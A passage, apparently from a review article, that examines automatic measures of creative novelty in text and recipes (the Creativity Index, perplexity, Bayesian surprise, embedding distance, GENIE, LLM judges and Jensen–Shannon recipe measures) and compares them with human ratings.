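A possible explanation is that a published author usually has a reason for an odd phrase, while a model that picks words partly at random will sometimes produce one by accident. The study doesn't test this, because it compares phrases already in the passages and doesn't vary how the models pick words. The *New Yorker*'s editors would also have removed many human phrases that didn't work.

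To see whether stronger models did better, the researchers had GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 write five passages each, and four of the writers annotated them. For both models, the odds that an expression would be judged creative were about half the odds for human writing, much the same as for OLMo. GPT-5 wrote of someone who said the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is new, but a writer judged that it didn't fit the passage. Novelty again seemed to reduce fit, though the effect was not statistically significant. The sample was only ten passages, and the researchers could only estimate novelty roughly because the companies don't publish their training data. Both models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

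### Language models as judges

If counting sequences isn't enough, a language model might be able to read a passage as the writers did. Saakyan and colleagues gave several models the passages the writers had annotated and asked them to pick out the expressions the writers had found novel and, separately, those the writers thought didn't fit. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of a model's choices that matched the writers' with the share of the writers' choices that the model found. A perfect score was unrealistic because the writers often disagreed with each other.

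Given a few examples, GPT-5 scored about 41 at identifying novel expressions and about 14 at identifying expressions that didn't fit, compared with 10 and 2 for random selection. Other leading models did about as well, and models that the researchers trained for the task did worse. So the models were much better at identifying novel expressions than ones that didn't fit, and raw novelty scores don't measure fit.

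The researchers then tested GPT-5 on a separate set of 450 comparisons, in which three expert writers had chosen between a trained writer's imitation of a famous author and a model's. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions per word. The Creativity Index also predicted their choices, but slightly less well. Adding the index to GPT-5's counts didn't improve the prediction, and adding the counts to the index improved it only slightly, which could have been chance. GPT-5's counts of ill-fitting expressions didn't predict the experts' choices.

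The Creativity Index worked here, but it does badly elsewhere. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and readers' creativity ratings of whole stories. The experts here were choosing between a person's passage and a model's, which the index was already known to distinguish. It may have predicted their preference for human writing without measuring what they liked about it.

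### Stock phrases and copying

Lu, Sclar and colleagues also turned the index into a detector that labels low-scoring texts as machine-written. It beat DetectGPT, then the strongest detector that needed no training, on every kind of text they tried, and it beat the best trained detector on five of the six kinds. These tests all used older models, so the detector would need to be tested on current ones before anyone relied on it today.

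The search also shows which phrases a text shares with others. In one example, ChatGPT wrote an abstract for a literary scholar's paper about poetry and AI, given only the paper's title. The search found "However, the question remains" in an article about recruitment, and the abstract's opening words about the advancement of technology on a page about an electronic device. These are stock phrases that occur in many places, so ChatGPT didn't necessarily copy them from either page. The scholar's own abstract contained far fewer matches.

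Most sequences of twelve or more words are new, so two texts that share thirty words in a row almost certainly have a common source, even if it is only a well-known quotation. A matching document may not be that source, because the same words can appear on many pages, including pages outside the corpus. Still, comparing exact words is a suitable way to find copied wording, though not to judge creativity.

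Saakyan and colleagues used the method this way in their own study. Before giving passages to the writers, they searched the models' training data for fifteen-word sequences from the beginning, middle and end of each passage, so they could discard any passage that was already there. The search service was unreliable and missed two passages, which they later found and removed from the analysis.

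## Surprise, distance in meaning and agreement with readers

Some researchers measure how unexpected a text is, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to its words. This differs from checking whether phrases appear in a corpus, because a phrase missing from the corpus can still be predictable and familiar words can appear in unexpected places. Others compare texts by meaning, so that a reworded cliché still counts as a cliché. Several recent studies have compared such scores with readers' judgments and found mostly poor agreement.

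### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a word is

−log₂ p(word, given the words before it),

where p is the probability that a language model assigned to the word. The unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If a model gives "doctor" a probability of 1/16 after "Grandmother married a", the word's surprisal is 4 bits. If it gives "lighthouse" 1/4,096, the surprisal is 12 bits.

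Perplexity converts the average surprisal of a text into a single number:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits).

A perplexity of 16 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely words. Suppose "Grandmother", "married" and "a" have surprisals of 6, 5 and 1 bits. If "doctor" comes next with a surprisal of 4 bits, the sentence averages 4 bits per word, for a perplexity of 16. If "lighthouse" comes next with a surprisal of 12 bits, the average is 6 bits and the perplexity is 64. Saakyan and colleagues calculated their probabilities from phrase counts, but most researchers use a neural language model.

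Random text gets an extremely high perplexity score. Suppose tokens (words or pieces of words) are picked at random, with equal probability, from a model's vocabulary of V tokens. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can make some tokens less surprising only by making others more so. Because surprisal is logarithmic, the increases outweigh the decreases, and the average is at least log₂ V bits per token whatever the model predicts. Llama 3, which Tutone and colleagues used to measure perplexity, has about 128,000 tokens. Random text should therefore average at least about 17 bits per token, a perplexity of about 128,000 or more, compared with an average perplexity of about 7 for the film plots in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*. To score reliably higher than random text, you would have to pick tokens to which the model gives especially low probabilities.

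Surprisal also misses some things that surprise people. In a fair lottery, the draws 22-23-24-25-26-27 and 12-22-27-37-38-42 are equally probable and so have the same surprisal, but only the first would surprise most people.

Another problem is that averaging can hide one striking turn among predictable words. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Ideal Quote?*, encountered this while building a program that recommends quotations. The beginning of Edison's remark about genius, inspiration and perspiration may be hard to predict in a given passage, but after the first few words the rest is almost certain, which lowers the average. Their program therefore gives most weight to the words where predictability changes abruptly, and measures how much harder those words are to predict in the passage than on their own.

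### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise by how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world. After seeing some data D, the observer uses Bayes' theorem to update this to P(M | D). The surprise is

S = the sum over all M of P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)].

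This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. Itti and Baldi call its unit the "wow".

Suppose the reader of a detective story thinks the butler and the niece are equally likely to be guilty. A letter then turns up that is nine times as likely if the butler did it as if the niece did. The reader's probabilities move from 50% each to 90% for the butler and 10% for the niece, and the surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 wows.

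Suppose the next page contains 2,000 random letters and spaces because of a printing fault. Its surprisal is very high, about 9,500 bits. But the page is just as improbable if the butler is guilty as if the niece is, so the reader's beliefs about the murder stay the same and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

The fault itself would surprise a real reader. We can include this by adding the hypothesis that the copy is misprinted, with a prior probability of, say, 1 in 1,000. The first garbled page makes the reader almost certain of it, which produces about 10 wows. A second garbled page still has a surprisal of about 9,500 bits, but it adds almost no wows because the reader already believes that the copy is faulty. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses the same contrast as the "snow-screen paradox", named after the random dots on an untuned television.

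Itti and Baldi tested their definition by tracking the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. A program used simple features such as colour and movement to calculate how surprising each part of the picture was. Bayesian surprise predicted where people looked better than the five other measures they tried, and 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average. This is good evidence about attention to moving pictures, but beliefs about a patch of colour are much simpler than beliefs about a plot.

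To calculate Bayesian surprise for a story, someone has to choose a reader, list the hypotheses that reader might hold and assign each one a probability. The measure can also fail for Boden's most radical cases, because Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero. If listeners had given no probability to serious music without a home key, the formula could not describe how Schoenberg changed their minds.

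### Embedding distance

For two embeddings u and v, each a list of numbers, the usual formula is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u, treated as an arrow. With only two numbers in each list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are 1 apart. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, which between them reflect topic, tone, vocabulary and much else. A large distance therefore doesn't tell you what is unusual about a text.

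Lu, Liu and colleagues tried to isolate ideas by having a model extract five core concepts from each text, then averaging the distances between those concepts. They compared 30 creative and 30 uncreative texts in each of three fields. The scores barely differed for film plots (0.447 and 0.421) and were identical for practical solutions (0.402). But this score measures how varied the concepts are within one text. A conventional story could do well by including unrelated concepts such as a baker, a comet and a divorce, so the result is weak evidence about distance from earlier work.

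### Asking the same questions of every story

*GENIE* replaces the single distance with questions about particular features of a story. Its designers had a language model list the features that matter in creative writing and settled on six: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. For each writing prompt, a model generates questions, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each one to a feature. Another model answers the questions for the new story and for every story in a stated population, then rates how alike the answers are. For a story y and a question q,

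G(y, q) = the average of d(a(y, q), a(r, q)) over every story r in the population,

where a(y, q) is the answer for story y and d is the dissimilarity of two answers. A feature's score is the average over its questions, and the final result is six separate numbers. A retired detective's last case on a lunar farm might score low for plot and high for setting.

The main experiments used a population of 3,404 stories by 21 language models, so the scores measure how far a story departs from machine-written fiction. Like other averages over a reference set, they can miss a close copy of a single story.

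To test the method, the designers took 100 generated stories and had a model change one feature at a time, for example by moving the action to a glass factory inside a dormant volcano. They also had each story paraphrased three times. A measure of novel content should change with the edits but not with the paraphrases. The table gives the average change in each score as a multiple of its standard deviation. LitBench is a model trained on people's preferences between stories.

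| Change to the story | *GENIE* | Embedding distance | Creativity Index | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.06 | −0.45 |
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | −0.48 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 | −1.53 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 | −0.94 |

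Paraphrasing raised the Creativity Index more than five of the six kinds of edit did, as expected, because the index measures wording. Embedding distance passed the designers' statistical test for insensitivity to paraphrasing, but paraphrasing still changed it about twice as much as changing the plot did. LitBench's scores fell every time. Some of the edits were forced, such as one that retold a story in the collective voice of some canned goods, so the lower scores probably reflected worse writing.

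*GENIE* does best on this test, but its scores don't fully separate the features. When the editing model changed the characters or the style, the score for another feature changed more than the score for the edited one. The test also favours *GENIE* somewhat, because the edits altered the same six features that its questions cover. The results show that the method detects changes of content, but not that readers would find the edited stories fresher. To check part of the process, human annotators rated 3,000 pairs of answers for similarity, and the model's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other.

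Incoherent stories can look artificially novel here too, so the designers removed them before scoring. They acknowledge that their method measures novelty separately from quality.

### Tutone and colleagues' comparison with readers

Tutone and colleagues compared automatic scores with readers' ratings of 200 short stories. They took 100 from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 each from other prompts on the same forum. Volunteers who didn't know where a story came from rated it from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including novelty, surprise, value and overall creativity.

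The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity and at most 0.11 with any other dimension, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost all the dimensions, the strongest being −0.23 for effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred more predictable stories. This pattern came mainly from the human stories. Clumsy sentences and typing errors, which make a text harder to predict, may explain it. Stories whose sentences were further apart in meaning also tended to get lower ratings, perhaps because they wandered.

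The ratings were noisy, with only 441 sets from 115 volunteers, or about 2.2 per story. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, but it probably can't account for a figure as low as 0.07. Even if two readers' ratings of the same story had a correlation of just 0.3, a perfect measure of creativity would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with the average rating per story. Sampling error with 200 stories is about 0.14 in either direction.

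Translation is a more serious problem. About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and they could read each story in English or Italian. Readers who chose Italian judged different words from those in the English text. The Creativity Index compares exact wording with a mostly English corpus, so it was unlikely to predict those readers' reactions to style.

Readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the generated stories 3.27, a difference that was not statistically significant. The generated stories scored significantly higher for elaboration and for authenticity, which the questionnaire described as a genuine and personal voice. The human writers were forum users, so we can't infer from these scores how the models compare with published authors.

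*CLIN* had better results, though with much shorter texts. Its score, a product of perplexity and embedding distance, correlated at 0.45 with five people's originality ratings of 200 Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. The raters judged originality rather than creativity as a whole, and a single sentence gives a reader little else to judge.

### The same measures in other fields

Perplexity did no better on the film plots, practical solutions and research papers that Lu, Liu and colleagues had labelled creative or uncreative. They also had language models rate the texts, and reported the results of the best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

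| Texts (creative / uncreative) | Perplexity | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Film plots: human / generated | 7.03 / 7.36 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Solutions: unconventional / conventional | 13.98 / 14.11 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Paper introductions: accepted / rejected | 8.62 / 8.50 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The uncreative texts had higher perplexity in two of the three fields, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation in all three. The Creativity Index distinguished creative from uncreative texts only for film plots.

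The labels are also imperfect. People shown 30 pairs of texts from each field chose the one labelled creative 73% of the time, so a measure that matched human judgement exactly would still disagree with many of the labels. Conference acceptance is an especially rough sign of creativity, even though the researchers matched the papers on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation.

### Language models as judges of whole texts

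Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, judged the stories in Tutone and colleagues' study. It gave every generated story 5 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but Llama didn't write any of the stories, so "a preference for machine-written prose" is a better description.

For overall creativity, this preference is hard to distinguish from that of the readers, because the gap between the generated and human stories was 0.10 points for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. Ratings of novelty and surprise give clearer evidence of bias. The judge rated the generated stories 0.70 points higher for novelty, compared with 0.15 for the readers. It also rated them as more surprising, while readers rated the human stories slightly higher on surprise.

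A judge that gives every generated story the same score is no help in choosing between them. Its scores for the human stories varied more but agreed only weakly with readers' scores, with rank correlations of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores, so detail may have raised them. It also tended to give higher originality scores to stories that were easier for it to predict.

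Unlike judges that prefer machine prose, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated human film plots about one standard deviation above generated ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues nonetheless report an accuracy of only 51% on the plots, barely better than guessing. To count as creative, a plot had to score at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and only 3 of the 300 did. A lower threshold would probably have given much higher accuracy.

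The evidence of instability is more worrying. Changing the question from whether a solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional" produced contradictory answers in about 20% of cases. For research papers, models' ratings of a paper's contribution correlated with reviewers' ratings at 0.234 at most.

According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, model judges' rankings of story-writing systems correlate highly with people's, but their agreement with people about individual stories is moderate to weak. Averaging hundreds of stories partly cancels out errors about single stories, but it would not remove a bias towards one kind of writer.

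Creativity ratings also depend on the judge. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,103 ideas, found a moderate correlation between models' ratings and people's. The models generally relied on fewer standards than people did, and different models judged different ideas creative.

### Why single phrases gave a clearer signal

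Saakyan and colleagues found that unusual wording roughly doubled the odds that a professional writer would call a phrase creative, and that GPT-5 could find many of the phrases writers considered novel. These results look very different from a correlation of 0.07 and a judge that gives everything the top score.

The two studies' results on wording are much closer than they appear, because part of the contrast comes from the statistics. The writers rated only about 7% of expressions as novel, and slightly fewer as creative. When an outcome is that rare, an odds ratio of 1.96 per standard deviation corresponds, by a rough conversion, to a correlation of only about 0.16. A correlation of that size is easy to detect with thousands of ratings, but would only just reach statistical significance with 200 stories.

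The rest probably has more to do with what people were judging. A 400-word story might have 40 phrases, two of them brilliant. A study of phrases compares those two with the other 38. The Creativity Index gives one figure for all 40, which the two brilliant phrases barely change. Readers who rate the whole story also respond to its plot, characters and ending, which may be original even if every sentence is plain.

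The raters differed too. Three trained and paid writers read each of Saakyan and colleagues' main passages closely, and the analysis adjusted for some writers rating more generously than others. In Tutone and colleagues' study, different volunteers rated different stories, so a story could score poorly because its reader was strict. The questions also differed, although both studies used the word "creativity". The writers judged the novelty of each phrase separately, which is close to what a novelty score measures. The volunteers' creativity question covered ingenuity, imagination and a "wow factor".

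There is some evidence that the type of reader matters. Saakyan and colleagues also applied GPT-5's phrase counts to 450 choices made by ordinary users of a public website that compares models. These users again tended to choose the passage with more novel phrases, but the effect was weaker than with experts (an odds ratio of 1.24 versus 1.88) and not quite statistically significant. They also tended to avoid passages with more phrases that GPT-5 labeled ill-fitting, while such phrases had no detectable effect on the experts' choices. The comparison is imperfect because the users were choosing between two models' texts and the experts between a person's and a model's.

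GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Llama 3.3, and it also had an easier task as a judge. It only had to pick out phrases, which avoids scores bunching at the top of a five-point scale. Nobody has yet given both models both tasks, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the task.

### What the scores leave out

None of the novelty scores in these studies includes Boden's condition of value. Without it, even a perfect measure of novelty can be uncorrelated with creativity. Suppose four stories have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and value scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that creativity is novelty multiplied by value. Their creativity scores are then 4, 6, 6 and 4, and the correlation between novelty and creativity is zero.

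A low correlation with creativity therefore doesn't prove that a score fails to measure novelty. But the Creativity Index also failed to predict how novel or original Tutone and colleagues' readers found the stories, so its omission of value explains at most part of its low correlation with creativity.

Readers take value into account when they judge creativity. In that study, their creativity ratings were related to value and effectiveness as well as to novelty, originality and surprise. When people rated the Persian texts for *CLIN*, their creativity ratings correlated about as strongly with attractiveness (0.57) as with originality (0.58). Model judges agreed with people least on attractiveness, where the average correlation across seven models was 0.07, compared with about 0.40 for originality. Adding a model's opinion to a novelty score is therefore a doubtful way to meet the value condition,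 at least with the 2025 models that this study used.

What counts as value depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues asked 964 people what makes an ideal quotation, and on a scale from 0 to 10 they rated fit with the context 9.1 and novelty 7.4. The qualities that make people enjoy a story may differ from those that make them call it creative. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, had 115 people each read one of 12 generated stories. Empathy with the characters was the best predictor of enjoyment but contributed almost nothing to ratings of creativity. Fresh vocabulary contributed to ratings of creativity once readers had thought about the story in detail, but hardly at all to enjoyment. Exactly how much each quality contributes is uncertain with so few stories, especially as the qualities tend to occur together.

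An average rating can also hide disagreement about a story's value. In the same study, readers mostly agreed about the highest-rated stories but disagreed much more about those with middling scores. A story with an average of 4.5 out of 7 had often impressed some readers but not others.

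## Divergence from a national baseline: five measures tested on recipes

A recipe can be new in one country and ordinary in another, like mango with chilli. In *Crossing Boundaries*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2025) therefore built a reference set for each dish from English-language recipes from its home country. They used five measures to compare each set with versions of the dish from other countries, then tested whether recipes from more distant countries differed more.

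### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Carichon and colleagues keep only a recipe's nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, and reduce each word to its dictionary form, so "carrots" becomes "carrot". This leaves about 70 words in an average recipe. They divide each word's count by the total to get a probability distribution, then measure how far apart two such distributions are.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (D_KL), which Itti and Baldi used to compare beliefs, works badly here because it becomes infinite if the first distribution contains a word that the second lacks. Almost any two recipes would be infinitely far apart. The Jensen–Shannon divergence solves this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two:

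M = π₁P + π₂Q

D_JS(P‖Q) = π₁ × D_KL(P‖M) + π₂ × D_KL(Q‖M),

where P is the reference, Q is the new recipe, and π₁ and π₂ are weights that add up to 1. Any word in P or Q is also in M, so the result is always finite. With equal weights it runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that share no words.

Suppose the reference consists of couscous, lamb, carrot and cumin in equal proportions, and the new recipe consists of couscous, chicken, carrot and jerk, a hot Jamaican seasoning. The contribution of each word is

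−mᵢ log₂ mᵢ + π₁pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + π₂qᵢ log₂ qᵢ,

where pᵢ, qᵢ and mᵢ are the word's probabilities in P, Q and M, and 0 × log₂ 0 counts as zero. With equal weights, this gives:

| Word | Reference (p) | New recipe (q) | Mixture (m) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| couscous | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| carrot | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| lamb | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| cumin | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
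| chicken | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| jerk | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The divergence is the sum of the last column, 0.5 bits. It stays at 0.5 bits if we replace "chicken" and "jerk" with "optional" and "taste", which appear in recipe phrases like "salt to taste". The formula uses only the frequencies, so a Jamaican seasoning and recipe boilerplate count equally as long as both are missing from the reference.

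The weights matter more than they might seem to. Carichon and colleagues describe them as proportional to the sizes of the two texts. On average they compare a new recipe with about 61 reference recipes, so if all the recipes are equally long, the reference gets a weight of 61/62 and the new recipe 1/62. The largest possible divergence is then

−π₁ log₂ π₁ − π₂ log₂ π₂ ≈ 0.12 bits,

and the couscous example drops from 0.5 to 0.06. This maximum also changes from dish to dish. It would be about 0.92 bits for a dish with two reference recipes and 0.05 for one with 167, so raw scores for different dishes would hardly be comparable.

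Later results suggest that the weights were nearer to equal in practice. Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, applied the same measures to recipes by eight language models and found average divergences from the pooled reference of about 0.38 to 0.55. With size-proportional weights, even recipes that shared no words with their references could average 0.38 only if the typical reference set held about a dozen recipes or fewer. Some sets are that small, so the results don't rule out size-proportional weights.

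### From one divergence to five measures

The first measure, Newness, looks at individual words. A word counts only if its contribution to the divergence exceeds a threshold, which Carichon and colleagues set by taking each reference recipe out in turn and comparing it with the others. A word in a Jamaican version therefore has to stand out more than the words of one Moroccan recipe usually do among other Moroccan recipes. The score is

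Newness = 0.8 × Appearance + 0.2 × Disappearance,

where Appearance is the number of words that became significantly more frequent, divided by the number of words in the new recipe, and Disappearance is the equivalent for words that became less frequent. If all four changed words in the example pass the threshold, Newness is 0.8 × 2/4 + 0.2 × 2/4 = 0.5. The researchers chose 0.8 and 0.2 to favour new words over lost ones. A Moroccan cook might think that leaving out the cumin mattered more than adding the jerk.

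Uniqueness is the Jensen–Shannon divergence itself, with P pooled from all the reference recipes for a dish:

Uniqueness = D_JS(P‖Q).

The pooled distribution is meant to represent the prototype, the typical version people have in mind, but an average may not match anything people cook. If half the reference recipes use lamb and half use chicken, the pool contains a moderate amount of each. A recipe with couscous, carrot, cumin and lamb would then score about 0.08 with equal weights, even though it is identical to half the reference set.

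Difference compares the new recipe with each reference recipe separately:

Difference = the share of reference recipes r for which D_JS(r‖Q) ≥ ε,

where the threshold ε is the average divergence between two recipes in the reference set. These comparisons are between single recipes, so the two weights will be fairly similar even if they depend on size.

Carichon and colleagues define a high Difference as being distant from all the reference recipes, but their formula doesn't require that. Three Moroccan recipes, A, B and C, might have divergences of 0.25 between A and B, 0.50 between A and C, and 0.45 between B and C. The threshold is the average, 0.40. A word-for-word copy of C is 0.50 from A, 0.45 from B and 0 from C. Two of those three distances exceed the threshold, so the copy gets a Difference of 2/3. A Jamaican recipe far from A and B but fairly close to C would get the same score.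 Chen and colleagues used the distance to the nearest reference text, which would be zero for the copy.

### Unexpected combinations

The other two measures concern combinations of words. They use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows whether two words occur near each other more often than chance would predict:

PMI(w, v) = log [p(w, v) / (p(w) × p(v))].

Here p(w, v) is how often the two words occur together within a window of three words. If "chicken" and "jerk" each make up one word in 50, they would occur together by chance one time in 2,500. If they actually occur together one time in 100, the ratio is 25 and the PMI is positive.

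New Surprise counts the word pairs that have a positive PMI in the new recipe but are absent from the reference set or have no association there, then divides by the number of words in the new recipe. The Jamaican couscous recipe that Carichon and colleagues give as an example includes the instruction to toss chicken with jerk seasoning. Once "with" is removed, "chicken" and "jerk" are adjacent, and the pair counts as new if no Moroccan recipe combines them. Any new word will form new pairs with its neighbours, so the measure also responds to new ingredients.

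Divergent Surprise covers only the K words that the new recipe shares with the reference set:

Divergent Surprise = (1/K) × the sum of D_JS(aₖ‖bₖ) over the shared words k,

where aₖ is the pattern of PMI values between word k and other words in the reference set, and bₖ is its pattern in the new recipe. "Chicken" might keep company with "onion" and "cumin" in the Moroccan recipes but with "jerk" and "flour" in the Jamaican one. Carichon and colleagues relate this measure to Bayesian surprise, although it compares two tables of word associations and involves no observer who changes their mind.

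Seventy words is also very little text to estimate associations from. If two words each occur once in a recipe that short and happen to be neighbours, they occur together about 70 times as often as chance would predict. This is as true of "large" and "saucepan" as it is of "chicken" and "jerk". Much of what the surprise measures pick up in a single recipe may therefore be accidents of phrasing.

### The GlobalFusion recipes

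The data comes from RecipeNLG, a collection of 2,231,142 English-language recipes from the web, according to the project's GitHub page, *RecipeNLG*. The collection added more than a million recipes to an older one, Recipe1M+, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RecipeNLG*. Carichon and colleagues kept the recipes whose titles named a country or nationality, which left 135,385 recipes from 173 countries.

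From these they selected 500 pairs of a dish and a home country, covering 54 home countries, and named the result GlobalFusion. Moroccan couscous, for example, has 167 reference recipes and 426 variations from 35 countries. The average dish has 61 reference recipes and 209 variations from 19 countries, and the variations total 104,710. About 7% of the variations are recipes from the dish's home country, which the researchers moved out of the reference set to see, for example, how far an ordinary Moroccan couscous recipe lies from other Moroccan ones.

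Choosing the dishes took a lot of manual work. The researchers dropped breads because they have few ingredients, sauces because they occur inside many other dishes, and cocktails because people usually give a changed cocktail a new name. They grouped countries by their common ingredients and included dishes from every group. They matched different names for the same dish, such as "crêpes" and "French pancakes".

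One of their matches shows how hard this is. They treated "piroshki" as another way of writing "pierogi", but piroshki are usually Russian stuffed buns, while pierogi are Polish dumplings. A high score for a Russian recipe in that comparison might just mean that the recipe is for a different food.

The reference sets also vary widely in size. A dish needed only two reference recipes and two variations to qualify, and the standard deviation of the number of reference recipes is 147, more than twice the mean. A smaller set leaves out more ordinary words and combinations, which can then count as new when they appear in a variation. Carichon and colleagues found that Newness and New Surprise were higher for dishes with fewer reference recipes, which they interpret as a sign of less familiarity with the dish. The small samples could also explain the higher scores. People in Morocco can know their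 national dish well even if few English-language websites describe it.

### Four kinds of cultural distance

To find out whether textual divergence reflects culture, the researchers compared it with four existing measures of the distance between countries.

The first uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes according to their people's answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. If two countries have coordinates (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the distance between them is

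√[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²].

Geographical distance is the number of kilometres between the two capitals. Linguistic distance compares the two countries' closest major languages, and religious distance compares their major religions. Both come from data collected in 2015.

All four treat a country as a single point. Two countries that share a major language have the smallest possible linguistic distance, even if most of their people speak other languages. A distance is also the same in both directions, but novelty needn't be. Jamaican cooks may know more about Moroccan food than Moroccan cooks know about Jamaican food, or the reverse, and the distance between the countries can't reflect that.

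Using four distances is still a sensible precaution, because each has different faults. Geography affects cooking partly through climate and crops, so a correlation with geographic distance alone would be poor evidence about culture. If distances in values and religion showed a similar pattern, it would be harder to attribute the whole effect to climate and crops.

### Small correlations in a large sample

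The correlations between the five measures and the four distances run from −0.069 to 0.274. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, known as R². This table shows that share, as a percentage, for each measure alone, and for a full model that combines the five measures with three control variables:

| Measure | Values | Geography | Language | Religion |
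|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniqueness | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Difference | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| New Surprise | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Divergent Surprise | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Full model | 5.4 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 14.5 |

Two of the figures for religion differ from the published ones because Carichon and colleagues seem to have swapped them. They list 2.2% for New Surprise and 7.5% for Divergent Surprise. For a given distance, a measure's R² depends on the slope of its regression line and on how much the measure varies. The slopes and R² values for the other three distances imply that New Surprise has about 4.6 to 5.1 times the variance of Divergent Surprise. Given the slopes for religion, 0.27 for New Surprise and 0.32 for Divergent Surprise, the R² of New Surprise should be a little over three times that of Divergent Surprise. With the figures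 swapped back, the ratio is 3.4.

New Surprise is the measure most closely related to distance, with its highest correlation, 0.274, for religion. That is still a weak predictor for any single recipe. If New Surprise and religious distance both followed a normal distribution, guessing that the recipe with the higher New Surprise of two came from the more religiously distant country would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

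Newness has the opposite relationship with distance from the one the researchers expected. Its lowest correlation, −0.069, is with distance in values, so recipes from countries with more distant values had slightly less new vocabulary. In the full model, its coefficient is negative for all four distances. For geographic distance, it is −18,220 km per unit of Newness, but average scores for generated recipes in the 2026 study by Carichon and colleagues ranged only from about 0.004 to 0.045. An increase of 0.01 corresponds to a decrease of about 182 km.

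Nearly all these relationships have p-values that round to zero. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no relationship, and it depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the relationship. With about 105,000 independent recipes, a correlation of 0.006 would give p < 0.05, although it would account for less than 0.004% of the variation. The p-values are good evidence that the correlations aren't exactly zero, but there was little reason to expect that they would be, and p-values don't show whether a correlation is big enough to matter.

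The recipes aren't independent either. Every Jamaican version of a Moroccan dish has the same four distances, because these depend only on the two countries. Five hundred dishes with variations from 19 countries each make about 9,600 combinations of dish and country, many of which involve the same two countries. Some recipes may also appear more than once. Mexican lasagna recipes, for example, are variations on the Italian dish, but "Mexican lasagna" is also one of the 500 dishes, with its own reference set. The study therefore has far fewer than 105,000 independent observations, and clustering the recipes by country pair would give more realistic p-values.

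The low R² values can fairly be defended because recipes from a single country vary a great deal. Even a perfect measure of a country's cooking would correlate imperfectly with distance for individual recipes, and averaging each country's recipes might give a much clearer relationship. Carichon and colleagues add that a recipe describes only a small part of a culture, and they reasonably conclude that their measures capture "a small portion" of cultural differences. But a correlation could also arise if the measures only separated home recipes from foreign ones, without distinguishing a neighbouring country from a distant one.

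### Length, vocabulary and new ingredients

The five measures often disagree. The correlation is 0.46 between New Surprise and Divergent Surprise, and 0.39 between Uniqueness and Difference. It is −0.33 between Uniqueness and Divergent Surprise, so recipes that are further from the prototype by Uniqueness tend to have less surprising combinations by Divergent Surprise. Carichon and colleagues argue that each measure captures a different aspect of novelty. That may be right, but the measures would also disagree if some of them mostly captured something other than novelty.

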